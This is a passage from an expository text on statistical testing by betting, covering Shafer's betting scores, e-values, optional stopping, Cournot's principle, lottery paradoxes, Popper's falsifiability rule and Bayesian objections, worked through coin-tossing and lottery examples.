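Betting as if heads had probability 0.7 means buying tickets in the proportion described above. This multiplies the capital by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 on heads and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 on tails. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the capital is 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰, or about 3,700. No other fixed bias would have done better, because 0.7 is exactly the share of heads that occurred, but the tester had to guess it beforehand. The strategy loses money if fewer than 61 of the 100 tosses land heads.

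A tester without a good guess at the bias can divide the initial stake equally among all biases from 0 to 1 and let each part grow or shrink separately. The final capital is the average over all the parts, which is 2¹⁰⁰ divided by the product of 101 and the number of ways to choose 70 tosses out of 100, or about 430. The parts staked on tails, or on a bias close to 1, end up with almost nothing, while those near 0.7 make nearly all the money. Staking everything on 0.7 from the start would have produced almost nine times as much, but dividing the stake protects the tester against a bad guess and would have made just as much from 70 tails.

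In this strategy, the tester bets before each toss as if the probability of heads were the standard estimate from the tosses so far, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2).

The p-value is about 1 in 25,000, so someone who had bet in advance on getting 70 or more heads would have multiplied their money by about 25,000. But nobody chose the number 70 before the tosses, and with 69 heads the same bet would have paid nothing. Even if the coin had a bias of 0.7, the bet would have lost everything about 45% of the time. The reciprocal of a p-value is what a tester could have won by knowing the result in advance, so it overstates the evidence compared with a real bet.

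### Bets as likelihood ratios

The factors 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5 are examples of a general rule, which Shafer derives as follows. Let P be a distribution that gives every possible outcome y a positive probability P(y), and let S(y) be a nonnegative payoff that costs 1. The price is the payoff's expected value under P, so the products S(y)P(y) add up to 1. None of them is negative, so they form a probability distribution Q, and S(y) = Q(y)/P(y).

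Every bet against P is therefore a likelihood ratio, the outcome's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. Conversely, the ratio Q(y)/P(y) is a bet that costs 1 for any distribution Q. So a tester who chooses a bet also chooses an alternative hypothesis, even without having one in mind.

A bet on a single event implies an alternative in which the event is certain. The bet on 70 or more heads, for instance, implies that the coin cannot land heads fewer than 70 times, which few people would believe about any coin.

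A tester who does believe in a particular Q has a good reason to bet Q/P. Successive bets multiply the capital, so their logarithms add up, and over many rounds the capital grows fastest if each bet has the largest possible expected logarithm. When Q is correct, that bet is Q/P. Its expected logarithm also gives the tester a target before the data arrive. If each of 100 tosses has probability 0.7 of heads, the target is about 3,700. Shafer calls this the implied target and suggests that journals publish it alongside the result.

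In Shafer's example of why the target matters, a measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 10, and its mean is 0 under P and 1 under Q. A measurement of 30 has a p-value of about 0.001 under P, which seems like strong evidence against P. But such a value is hardly more likely under Q, so the bet Q/P multiplies the tester's money by only 1.34. The bet's implied target was 1.005, so the tester could have known beforehand that the study would barely distinguish the two hypotheses. The result does not show that P is right, since a distribution quite unlike Q may explain the measurement much better than either.

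### Stopping, continuing and changing strategy

In the 1930s Joseph Rhine's laboratory at Duke University tested people for extrasensory perception. According to Shafer, it stopped testing each subject once their success rate seemed statistically significant, and then combined the results. The Duke mathematician Joseph Greenwood, who looked for a way to correct for this, introduced the term "optional stopping".

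Deciding when to stop as the data come in is a problem for p-values because a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To list the results that count, the tester must know what they would have done if the data had come out differently. If they would have stopped early after a good start, or run another hundred tosses after a disappointing one, the list changes and so does the p-value. A tester who decides as they go along doesn't have this list, so they can't calculate a valid p-value.

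Testing a hypothesis repeatedly as data accumulate can lead to false refutations. Suppose a tester checks a true hypothesis at the 5% level and, if it passes, doubles the data and checks again at the same level. The chance that at least one check rejects it is about 8%. If the tester keeps adding data and checking, they are certain to reject the hypothesis eventually.

Betting avoids the problem because each new bet is fair when the tester makes it, whatever happened before. Suppose one laboratory multiplies its stake by 8 and a second laboratory, encouraged by this, designs a new experiment and multiplies its stake by 5. Together they have multiplied the stake by 40, as if the second laboratory had begun with the first one's winnings. P-values can't simply be multiplied in this way. Two p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.01, but if the hypothesis is true, the product of two independent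 p-values is 0.01 or less about 5.6% of the time.

Shafer's principle for testing by betting is that someone who starts with one unit of capital, never adds more, and bets successively against a forecaster discredits the forecaster more, the more capital they have at the end. The tester may stop at any time, continue, or switch strategies, but the accounting has to be honest:

- **No new money.** Each bet may use only the capital left over from the previous ones.
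- **No selective reporting.** A tester who runs several bets in parallel must divide the total winnings by the total stake. For example, a scientist who tests 20 chemicals at the 5% level, with a stake of 1 on each, and gets one significant result has won 20 but also staked 20, which gives a factor of 1.
- **No counting of money already lost.** A tester who reached 500 and then kept betting until only 3 was left has to report 3.

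Ville's inequality justifies this method for optional stopping, where the tester has a full strategy from the start, but not for optional continuation, where the tester makes up the strategy along the way. The proof uses the expected value of the capital. If a team invents its next experiment partway through, this expected value depends on the probability that they would have invented a different one, and no theory under test supplies that probability. Shafer once said that the inequality justified the whole method, and now calls that claim careless. For optional continuation, he treats the betting principle as fundamental, not as a consequence of a theorem.

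This gap is smaller than it sounds. If the hypothesis's probabilities remain correct given everything the team knows, each improvised bet is still fair, and improvising gives no advantage. The question doesn't arise under the stricter criterion, where a hypothesis counts as refuted at level c only if a strategy fixed before the outcomes has multiplied its capital by at least c.

### From Ville to the present

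In 1928 the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed that in a random sequence, no rule for choosing which trials to bet on should improve a gambler's chances. Ville strengthened this condition in 1939 by requiring that a gambler who risks only a fixed sum should not be able to increase it indefinitely, even by varying the size of the bets and the side they bet on. Ville was interested in infinite sequences and didn't discuss statistical testing. His work brought martingales into probability theory, but Doob then turned them into a technical tool and dropped the betting interpretation.

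Shafer and Vladimir Vovk revived that interpretation, drawing on Dawid's work on judging forecasters by the forecasts they actually made. Their book *Probability and Finance* (2001) rebuilt much of probability theory from betting games. Economists had found that they could test the efficiency of financial markets only jointly with a model of how prices should behave, so a test might fail because the model was wrong. The book proposed instead treating the prices themselves as betting offers and checking whether a strategy multiplies its capital. A second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019), developed the theory further.

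Both books were about the foundations of probability, but Shafer's 2021 paper, which he presented to the Royal Statistical Society in September 2020, recommended betting as a way for scientists to report evidence. Other statisticians were developing the same idea under the name "e-value". Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen note in *Authors' Reply to the Discussion of 'Safe Testing'* (2025) that their paper on the subject drew responses from Bayesians, frequentists and those who measure evidence by likelihood.

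In 2026 Shafer restated the theory as five principles in a short article for the magazine *ERCIM News*. The first is the principle for testing by betting. The third is Cournot's principle, now limited to kinds of strategy that people have already tried against the forecaster. The test is now explicitly of a forecaster, which may be a theory, a person or an artificial intelligence.

### How large a factor is enough

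In the 2021 paper, Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. To compare this scale with p-values, he divides 1 by the square root of the p-value and subtracts 1. If the hypothesis is true and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the result has an expected value of 1, so it is a legitimate bet.

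| p-value | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 9.0 |
| 0.001 | 30.6 |
| 0.000001 | 999 |

Under this rule, the p-value for 70 heads converts to a factor of about 160, less than the factors of 430 and 3,700 that a tester could have achieved by betting directly.

Shafer chose the formula because it is easy to remember, but Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, finds that it agrees well with a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. That rule equates a p-value of 5% with a factor of about 3.2 and one of 1% with a factor of 10. Vovk also warns against converting back and forth between p-values and factors. A highly significant p-value of 0.5% becomes a factor of about 13, but the only efficient way to turn a factor into a p-value is to take its reciprocal, which gives 7.6%, no longer a significant result.

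By 2026 Shafer had stopped giving numbers and said that how large a gain refutes a hypothesis depends, partly on the reputation of the players. A large gain is more convincing if it comes from cautious, expert betting over many rounds than from careless bets inspired by magical thinking. This is sensible, but it means that the criterion alone doesn't settle whether a hypothesis is refuted. Under Ville's inequality, a hundredfold gain means the same thing whoever places the bets, provided that they fixed the strategy beforehand. Reputation can matter because outsiders may doubt that the strategy was fixed beforehand, or suspect that other bettors failed without telling anyone.

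A tester also doesn't have to choose a threshold before seeing the result. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, studies tests in which the tester picks the significance level α after looking at the data, and asks what should make such a test valid. He requires three things:

- Validity depends only on how often the test leads to each decision.
- It agrees with the usual definition when the level is fixed.
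- A random choice among valid tests, made without looking at the data, is valid, and a random choice among invalid tests is invalid.

Koning proves that only one criterion meets all three requirements. Under this criterion, a rejection at level α scores 1/α and a non-rejection scores 0. The test is valid if its average score under the hypothesis is at most 1, the same condition a bet must satisfy.

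P-values break the rule about random choices. In Koning's example, one procedure gives p-values of 0.01 or less 2% of the time under a true hypothesis, and another gives p-values of 0.05 or less 8% of the time, so both are invalid. Yet tossing a coin to choose between them produces a valid p-value. People who care only about a procedure's overall error rate may not object to this, so the proof makes the disagreement between the two approaches more precise but doesn't resolve it.

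### Objections to the 2021 paper

Several statisticians who discussed Shafer's paper doubted that betting is a good way to communicate. Dawid liked the idea but worried about the dubious moral connotations of gambling. Christian Hennig pointed out that gambling is a serious problem for many people and that attitudes to it differ between groups, including men and women. Harry Crane objected that a bet with play money has no point. Scientists already gain from publishing while society bears the harm from their mistakes, so Crane wanted them to risk something real. Shafer argues that the stake should be too small to care about, because the bet serves only to make a point. A small stake is enough for measuring evidence, since the factor by which the bet multiplies the stake is the same for any amount, but it doesn't change the incentives that concern Crane.

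Participants also asked for experiments to check whether people find betting easier to understand than p-values. Shafer replied with a thought experiment. He imagined telling teenagers either that he had turned $1 into $10 by betting against a weather app, or that errors as large as the app's were expected only 1% of the time, and asked which report they would remember. The first does seem more memorable, but that is only an intuition, and the participants had asked for experimental evidence.

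Hennig also worried that scientists who bet will want to win, just as they now want significant results. Shafer answered that they should try hard to win, and that journals could accept a study before anyone knows its result if the implied target is high and the alternative is plausible. A study with a high target is informative even if the bet loses.

The most important practical objection is that betting gives up statistical power. Ryan Martin noted that a betting score must be smaller than the reciprocal of the p-value, so procedures based on it are less efficient, and asked whether the betting interpretation is worth the loss. Vovk adds that the optimal p-value is often the same for many alternatives, while the best bet depends on the alternative. In the coin example, the p-value for 70 heads is 1 in 25,000 for any alternative biased towards heads, but the capital ranges from 220 to 3,700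 for biases between 0.6 and 0.8. Vovk concludes that the two methods should complement each other. P-values have the advantage for a single experiment with a fixed plan, but they lose it when the plan is open-ended, because the guarantee behind them no longer holds.

Dawid asked what a tester should do with no particular alternative in mind, and whether the tester might place many bets and report the best result. Shafer replied that a tester can do this with a suitable correction, but that averaging the bets is usually better, as in the strategy that spreads its stake over all biases. Testers who report the highest capital they reached instead of the final amount can correct for this by taking the square root of the peak and subtracting 1, so a peak of 400 counts as 19.

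Sander Greenland called the conversion formula for p-values unnatural and preferred to measure information with the negative base-2 logarithm of the p-value. Shafer answered that this quantity may be a good measure of information but isn't a bet, because its expected value is above 1 when the hypothesis is true.

Priyantha Wijayatunga asked why anyone should test a hypothesis that is obviously close enough. In one experiment, 104,490,000 trials produced 52,263,471 successes, a share of 0.50018. The p-value for a success probability of 1/2 is below 1%, although hardly anyone would care about such a small difference. The result of betting against 1/2 depends heavily on the bet chosen. A bettor who guessed the observed share exactly would have multiplied their money by nearly 700, while one who spread the stake uniformly over all biases would have lost more than 90% of it, because almost all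 of the stake was on biases far from 1/2.

Shafer replied by deciding how much precision matters and then widening the forecast into an interval. If the forecast is only that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, tickets on success cost 0.501 each, and someone who bought one before every trial would have lost about 0.0008 per ticket. The widened forecast is a partial hypothesis, and these data give no reason to reject it at its prices.

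## Which improbable events count: lotteries, hindsight and Popper's rule

A tester can refute a forecast with an improbable event or a winning bet, but must choose the event or bet beforehand. Without that condition, Cournot's principle contradicts itself, because every long experiment produces some improbable event.

### The lottery objection

The principle can't cover every event with a probability below some limit. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have 1,048,576 possible sequences, each with a probability just under Borel's human-scale limit of one in a million. The principle would then imply that each sequence will not occur, but one of them must. Fifty tosses produce the same contradiction at Borel's terrestrial limit of 10⁻¹⁵, and 167 tosses at his cosmic limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. Lowering the limit further doesn't help, because if a quantity varies continuously, every exact value has probability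 zero.

In *Ten Great Ideas about Chance*, Diaconis and Skyrms (2018) call the principle a fallacy in its boldest form, which says that events of small probability are physically impossible. The lottery refutes that form, since one of the supposedly impossible events has to happen. It doesn't refute a principle limited to events that somebody has singled out, because the contradiction arises only if every outcome is ruled out, and the limited principle doesn't rule them all out. According to Shafer, many mathematicians and philosophers nonetheless think the lottery refutes the principle in general.

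The American philosopher Henry Kyburg used a lottery in 1961 to raise a related problem about rational belief. Three rules look reasonable: accept a statement if it is probable enough, accept "A and B" if you accept A and accept B, and never accept a contradiction. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the first rule lets a person accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. The second lets them combine these into the statement that no ticket will win, which contradicts their knowledge that one will. Kyburg gave up the second rule.

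His paradox is about what a person may believe, while the objection to Cournot's principle is about what will happen, but the arithmetic is the same. Someone who predicts that 1,000 particular tickets will lose has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong about one of them. With 500,000 tickets the chance is 1/2, and with all million it is 1. Small chances of error therefore add up to little over a few predictions but can add up to certainty over a million.

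Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, adds a mild version of this limit to the principle by assuming that two practically certain events never exclude each other. This assumption is enough to prove that at most one distribution can govern a repeatable experiment. If two distributions gave an event different probabilities, each would make a different range of long-run frequencies practically certain, and the frequency could not fall in both ranges.

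Unlikely events occur all the time, but a statistical test rejects a hypothesis only if the result lands in a particular region. *Abandon Statistical Significance and Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this usual reply and points out that the result rarely lands there if the hypothesis is true. For example, only about 1 in 25,000 sequences of a hundred coin tosses contains 70 or more heads. The reply works as long as somebody chose the region before seeing the data.

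### Searching the data first

In 1843 Cournot described the problem with choosing an improbable event after seeing the data. Poisson had compared the share of boys among legitimate and illegitimate births, and other French statisticians looked for further differences, such as between the countryside and the cities. In Shafer's translation, Cournot observes that nothing limits the number of such comparisons. Births could also be grouped by birth order, season, first or second marriage, or the parents' ages, professions, wealth and religion. The more groupings a statistician tries, the more likely it is that chance alone will make one of the differences look remarkable.

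For the statistician who did the search, the probability of a chance finding still has a definite meaning, because it describes how often they would be misled if they repeated the same search many times. But the public usually sees only the result that seemed worth reporting, and not the unsuccessful groupings. A reader who doesn't know how many groupings the statistician tried has no rule for betting on whether the result is due to chance. Cournot thought such a reader could only judge, without numbers, how important the grouping was in itself.

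If each of 100 independent tests has a 1 in 20 chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, the chance that none rejects it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A search through 100 groupings with no real effect therefore has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one "discovery", and produces five on average. The table shows how this chance depends on the limit.

| Groupings searched | Limit of 1 in 20 | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 20,000 |
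|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 4.9% |

Cournot's limit for practical certainty was 1 in 20,000, which holds up fairly well even in a large search. The British statistician Ronald Fisher, whose 1925 handbook popularized the limit of 1 in 20, did not discuss the problem of selected results in the first edition. In 1936 he cautiously suggested a limit such as 1 in 1,000 for results that a researcher had selected.

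A correction for searching depends on agreement about what the search covered. In 1922 the British civil servant William Beveridge reported cycles in rainfall and wheat prices. He used roughly a test under which a random series has probability e⁻ʰ of showing, at a given frequency, a cycle at least h times as strong as expected, which is 0.7% for h = 5. The meteorologist Gilbert Walker objected that anyone who picks the strongest of many frequencies must allow for all the others. With 100 independent frequencies, the strongest is at least five times the expected strength with probability 1 − (1 − e⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 49%. Beveridge conceded the point, adjusted the assumptions in Walker's analysis, and kept his conclusions.

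### Popper's rule

Popper held that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, which made probability statements a problem for him. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, a translation of his 1934 book), he accepts that even repeated deviations can't contradict a probability statement, because a defender can always count them as one big accident in a longer sequence.

A defender who is free to do this can explain anything. In Popper's example, particles move at random, but the world lasts so long that it is almost certain to include a period when they all happen to obey the law of gravity. Our observations might come from that period.

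Popper's solution is for scientists to decide, as a matter of method, never to explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. He accepts that very improbable things happen. For example, the molecules of a small volume of gas might all withdraw for a moment into one part of it. But a physicist who saw this could not reproduce it, and so could never establish whether it was real or an observational error. If physicists can reproduce a deviation from the predicted value, Popper counts the probability hypothesis as falsified.

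The rule excludes lottery wins, since nobody can make the same ticket win again at will. It also makes chance findings from searches less likely to count. At a limit of 1 in 20, a search through 100 empty groupings is almost certain to find something, but the chance that any grouping also passes the same test on a second sample is 22%, and on a second and a third it is 1.2%. The tester uses the first sample to choose the event and the later ones to test it, so an event first noticed in hindsight is specified before those later tests.

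Popper also thought that physicists don't choose a limit for how small a probability must be, because they work with so many particles that the choice hardly matters. For example, a box might hold 10²⁰ gas molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. By the bound that applied to coin tosses, the probability that the share in the left half differs from 1/2 by more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ is below 1 in 1,000, and the probability that it differs by more than 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ is below 10⁻⁵⁰. No ordinary instrument could detect a deviation of either size.

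This works better for gases than for births or clinical trials, where samples are small enough for the limit to matter. Popper acknowledged in a later note that less extreme cases need "very subtle statistical methods". Some records, such as a century of share prices, are single histories that nobody can rerun.

The philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a more explicit rule in 1971. Like Popper, he wanted to connect probabilities with experience through falsifiability rather than through a definition of probability. In outline, his rule applies when the values of a quantity divide into a likely group, which has nearly all the probability, and an unlikely group, whose values are each much less probable than those in the likely group. A result in the unlikely group falsifies the hypothesis. A lottery draw can't falsify anything under this rule, because all the tickets are equally probable and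 so none belong to an unlikely group. Popper welcomed the rule in 1972 as "a most important contribution".

However, the verdict depends on which quantity the tester looks at. If the quantity is the number of heads in 100 tosses, 70 is in the unlikely group, but the full sequence has no unlikely group because every sequence is equally likely if the coin is fair. A tester who chooses the quantity after the tosses can count how many of them match the sequence that just occurred. That count is always 100, and no value is less likely, so the hypothesis that the coin is fair would always fail. Gillies's rule explains why a single ticket proves nothing, but it still relies on the tester to choose the quantity honestly.

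### The Bayesian objection

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, whose *Scientific Reasoning* (1989) is a standard defence of Bayesian methods, thought this approach was mistaken. They held that an observation counts against a hypothesis only in comparison with its rivals. Whether it does depends on how much more probable the rivals make the observation and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

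Howson compared statistical tests with medical ones. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If results with a probability of 1 in 20 or less count as refuting a hypothesis, a positive result refutes the hypothesis that the patient is healthy. But in a population of a million, 1,000 sick people test positive along with 49,950 healthy ones, so 98% of these refutations are wrong. Dethier notes that critics have used versions of this argument against all the main non-Bayesian accounts of testing, and that if it succeeds, it applies to all of them.

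In the example, the test rejects exactly 5% of healthy people, so it rejects no more than 5% of true hypotheses, as intended. But this doesn't guarantee that most rejections are right. Nobody can guarantee that without knowing how common the disease is.

The Bayesian view explains why some lottery wins look suspicious and others don't. Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, imagine that Donna wins a state lottery run by her husband, holding three of some ten million tickets. A stranger with three tickets would have had the same chance of winning a fair draw, but only Donna's win looks suspicious. Suppose there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the husband would rig the draw for Donna, and an equal chance that he would rig it for some other player, who could be any of four million. Then rigging is about 330 times as probable as luck if Donna wins, while luck is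 about 12,000 times as probable as rigging if a particular stranger with three tickets wins.

Part of the objection applies to testing by betting, because every bet against a distribution implies a rival. But the bettor doesn't have to believe the rival or say how probable it was beforehand, and the limit on false refutations holds whatever the rivals are. This is an advantage with partial hypotheses. In the running example, the probability that the first three bits are all 1 can be anything from 0 to 1/4. A Bayesian can't compare that with a rival's probability without first assigning weights to the distributions in the set, whereas the upper probability of 1/4 requires no weights.

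Mayo (2026), a philosopher of statistics, argues that Bayesian tests also have trouble with selection. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. For the same data and hypotheses, it is the same whether a researcher planned one comparison or tried a hundred and kept the best. It can therefore indicate strong evidence for a claim that nobody has seriously tried to find flaws in. A Bayesian can reply that a peculiar grouping was implausible to begin with, like a plot to enrich a particular stranger. This reply is fair, but it leaves the whole correction to the prior probabilities, which are hard for a reader to set without knowing how the researcher came to the grouping.

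### Naming the event in advance

The most direct reply to the lottery objection is to require the tester to specify the improbable event in advance. This removes the contradiction, because naming one ticket gives only one prediction, and it prevents the tester from choosing an event to fit the data. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, says that this requirement needs less emphasis when people test by betting.

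Applied strictly, it also excludes good evidence. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey, drew lots for decades to decide which party got the top line on the ballot. Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. If each draw gave them an even chance, the probability of 40 or more successes was 42/2⁴¹, about 1 in 52 billion. Apparently nobody had specified this event before the first draw, but it still seems to be evidence against an even chance. When the case reached the state's supreme court in 1985, the judges felt that something was wrong and suggested changes to the procedure.

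Requiring people to specify an event in advance also doesn't limit how many people can specify one. In the old French lottery, a draw picked five numbers from 90, which allows 43,949,268 combinations. The government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five, which would have been safe with a single player. But if ten million people had each chosen a combination at random, the chance that at least one would guess correctly would have been about 20%.

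### Requiring a simple description

Gurevich and Passmore relax the condition to cover cases like Caputo's. They require only that the description of the event be independent of the outcome, and they treat a very short description as independent because somebody could naturally have written it beforehand. In 41 tosses of a fair coin, a particular jumbled sequence is as improbable as 40 heads followed by a tail, but only the second has a very short description.

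There are fewer than 2²¹ descriptions of at most 20 binary digits. Even if each described a different sequence of 41 tosses, a fair coin would produce one of those sequences with probability below 2²¹/2⁴¹, or about one in a million. A tester can therefore test for all of these sequences at once, provided that the description language was fixed before the tosses.

A shorter description can justify choosing an event with a larger probability. In another of Gurevich and Passmore's cases, a court supposedly picks 50 prospective jurors at random from a million adults, and seven turn out to belong to a Facebook group of about 100 people that has discussed the trial. The chance of seven or more is about 1 in 10²⁰. They instead use the event "at least two", which is much shorter in their logical notation and still has a probability of only about 1 in 80,000.

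Their method also applies to partial hypotheses, because they require the event to be improbable under every distribution the hypothesis allows. In one example, Alice suspects that her former boyfriend Chris is stalking her. On ten nights, she and her partner pick a restaurant at random from 100 nearby, and Chris turns up on five of them. Under the hypothesis that he isn't stalking her, the chance of meeting him is at most 1/100 each night, independently of the other nights. The hypothesis doesn't specify the exact chance, because he may not be dining out. The upper probability of two or more meetings is 0.4%, and that of five or more is about 1 in 40 million.

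The weakness of this approach is that the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. "The winner is a close relative or friend of the organizer" is short only in a language that has words for these relationships. In a general-purpose programming language, describing Donna would probably take as many symbols as describing a stranger. Somebody has to decide which relationships are relevant, often after the result is public, and a rich enough vocabulary gives almost every ticket holder a short description. Gurevich and Passmore recommend a sparse vocabulary, ideally chosen by someone who doesn't know the outcome, which limits the influence of hindsight but doesn't eliminate it.

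### Requiring a simple betting strategy

In his 2024 account, Shafer applies the demand for simplicity to the bet. He calls a probability simple if a simple betting strategy proves it, and allows predictions only for events whose simple probabilities are close to 1. "Always stake 40% of your capital on heads" is a simple strategy, whereas a bet on one jumbled sequence of a thousand tosses needs a thousand separate instructions. People also don't have enough time to reach the contradiction. If the order of the five numbers in the French lottery matters, there are more than five billion possible draws, and nobody can make that many predictions.

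A strategy can also use only bets the forecaster offers, so in the running example no strategy can make money just because all the even-numbered bits are 1, however simple that event is to describe.

Small lotteries remain a problem. With 1,000 tickets, a bet on any one of them is simple, and someone could predict of each ticket in turn that it will lose. Shafer advises considering the total capital that multiple predictions use as well as their simplicity. Ten tickets at 1/1,000 each cost 1/100 and pay 1 if any of those ten predictions fails. Covering all 1,000 predictions costs 1, which is as much as the payoff, so together they are worthless. The same budget limits how many statements Kyburg's believer can safely combine. Even a simple bet must still be placed in advance, because there are many simple strategies, and a tester who has seen the data can pick one that would have won.

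### Strategies the forecaster has withstood before

Shafer narrowed the principle again in 2026, so that a high probability is no longer enough on its own. If a forecaster has consistently withstood certain betting strategies, one may predict that the forecaster will withstand a similar strategy in future. For example, if nobody has made money for three years by betting that it rains more often than a weather service forecasts, it is reasonable to expect such bets to fail next year too. The same prediction isn't justified for a new service that announces the same probabilities, because it has no such record.

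This answers the complaint that Cournot's principle tries to get facts about the world out of mathematics alone. The prediction now rests on experience, and as with any argument from experience, someone must decide which cases are similar. For example, three years of bets on rain in one city may or may not be a good guide to bets on snow in another. Popper made this point about induction in general, arguing that things are similar only in certain respects and that anything can count as a repetition of anything else from the right point of view.

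The restriction doesn't remove the lottery problem by itself either. In a weekly lottery with a million tickets, nearly every number has lost every time. The forecaster has therefore withstood bets on each of these numbers for years, which seems to justify predicting that each will lose next week. If the lottery always has a winner, we can't safely combine these predictions, so the limit on total capital is still necessary.

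Shafer's restriction applies only to predictions. Under his principle for testing by betting, someone who multiplies their capital by a thousand still discredits the forecaster, even if nobody has tried their strategy before.

### When only the winner reports

Suppose 1,024 people each bet one unit on a different sequence of ten coin tosses. One of them is certain to multiply their stake by 1,024. If the winning sequence is ten heads, the winner named a simple event in advance, used a simple strategy and followed all the rules, perhaps without knowing that the others existed. But the group as a whole staked 1,024 units and ended with 1,024, so there is no evidence that the coin is unfair.

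Shafer's rule that testers must divide their total winnings by their total stakes would give the right answer here only if somebody knew about all the bets. Losers have no reason to publish theirs, so a reader is in the same position as the readers of Cournot's statisticians.

A reader can still allow for bettors who may have stayed silent. If k people staked equal amounts and all but one lost everything, a gain by a factor of c for the winner is a gain by a factor of c/k for the group. A thousandfold gain means little if a thousand people might have been betting. A gain by a factor of 10¹⁵ would still be more than a hundred thousandfold for the group if everyone on Earth had bet. A public register of bets would be better, because readers could count the bettors instead of guessing.

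Having many forecasters doesn't cause the same difficulty. If a tester bets against several forecasters of the same outcome and multiplies the stake against each one by a large factor, Shafer counts them all as discredited, because the total stake has also grown by a large factor. A tester can refute a whole set of distributions in this way if the bets succeed against every member.

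## Testing a set of distributions with e-values

To refute a partial hypothesis, a tester has to discredit every distribution in a set. The set is usually infinite, so the tester can't bet against each distribution separately. But a single bet can be enough if its expected profit is zero or negative under every distribution in the set, because a large gain then counts against all of them.

### One bet against every member

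Statisticians call such a bet an e-variable. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (Dombowsky, Engelhardt and Ramdas, 2026) gives the usual definition. An e-variable for a set of distributions is a nonnegative payoff whose expected value is at most 1 under every member, that is, whose upper expectation is at most 1. The e-value is the amount it actually pays. If the set has only one member P, the likelihood ratios Q/P from the coin-tossing examples are e-variables.

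The limit on false refutations therefore also holds for sets of distributions. Whichever distribution in the set is true, the payoff reaches c with probability at most 1/c, so the tester doesn't need to know which one is true.

### Why every member has to fail

Suppose somebody tosses a coin 20 times. The hypothesis is that the probability of heads is the same on every toss and is either 1/4 or 3/4. A tester who thinks the coin is fair stakes 1 against each value. Against 1/4, each head doubles the capital and each tail multiplies it by 2/3. Against 3/4, the factors are swapped.

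After 5 heads and 15 tails, the bet against 3/4 has grown to about 4,300, while the bet against 1/4 has shrunk to 0.07. The tester has discredited 3/4, but 5 heads is the expected number in 20 tosses if the probability of heads is 1/4. The hypothesis is only that one of the two values is right, so it survives. After 10 heads and 10 tails, both bets stand at 17.8, so the evidence against the hypothesis as a whole is 17.8.

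*The E-measure* (Koning, 2026) takes as an axiom that the evidence against a hypothesis equals the least evidence against any hypothesis that implies it. A tester may therefore reject "P₁ or P₂" at a given level only after rejecting both P₁ and P₂ at that level. Shafer has the same rule for betting against several forecasters at once, and calls it the principle of multiple discredit. He points out that it reduces testing a statistical model, which is a family of distributions, to testing one forecaster.

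Growth in the total stake, which Shafer uses to justify the principle, is not enough on its own to refute the pair of biases 1/4 and 3/4. After 5 heads in 20 tosses, the tester has turned a total stake of 2 into about 4,300, nearly all of it from the bet against 3/4. The average of the two bets isn't an e-variable for the pair, because under a bias of 1/4 the bet against 3/4 is expected to grow by a factor of 5/3 on every toss, or about 27,000 over 20 tosses.

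The smaller of the two results is an e-variable. If the bias is 1/4, the smaller result is never more than the result of the bet against 1/4, which has an expected value of 1. The same argument works if the bias is 3/4. It also works for infinite sets of distributions, where a total stake would make no sense.

### Where Skeptic can profit in the running example

In the running example, the odd-numbered bits are fair flips and the even-numbered bits are open. Consider a bet on one even-numbered bit that turns each unit of capital into *a* if the bit is 0 and *b* if it is 1. One distribution in the set makes this bit certain to be 0 and another makes it certain to be 1, so neither *a* nor *b* can exceed 1, and Skeptic can't gain on this bit. For an odd-numbered bit, every distribution in the set gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so *a* and *b* need only add up to at most 2, and Skeptic can double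 the capital by guessing right.

Clerico (2026), in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, proves that a tester gains nothing from payoffs that don't break down into bets on single observations, provided the hypothesis places the same constraint on each new observation given the past. The result covers every e-process, a running measure of evidence that is an e-variable whenever the tester decides to stop. For any e-process against such a hypothesis, there is a strategy of successive one-round bets whose capital is at least as large as the e-process at every time, on every possible sequence.

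The running example fits this theorem if we put a dummy bit before bit 1 and treat each even-numbered bit and the odd-numbered bit after it as one observation. The best one-round bets then multiply the capital by 1 + s if the odd-numbered bit is 1 and by 1 − s if it is 0. The stake s can be any number from −1 to 1 and may depend on all earlier bits, including the even-numbered bit in the same pair. If bit 3 repeats bit 2, bit 5 repeats bit 4 and so on, a Skeptic who stakes everything on repetition from bit 3 onwards has 1,024 times the starting capital after bit 21.

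### The noisy sensor

Kosoy's faulty sensor reports 0, 1 or 2. The hypothesis is that each of these readings has a probability of at least 0.1 in every round, whatever came before. Unlike the running example, it never fixes an exact probability, so every bet is one-sided. A ticket that pays 1 unless the reading is 0 has an upper expectation of 0.9, and Forecaster sells it at that price but doesn't offer to buy it back at the same price.

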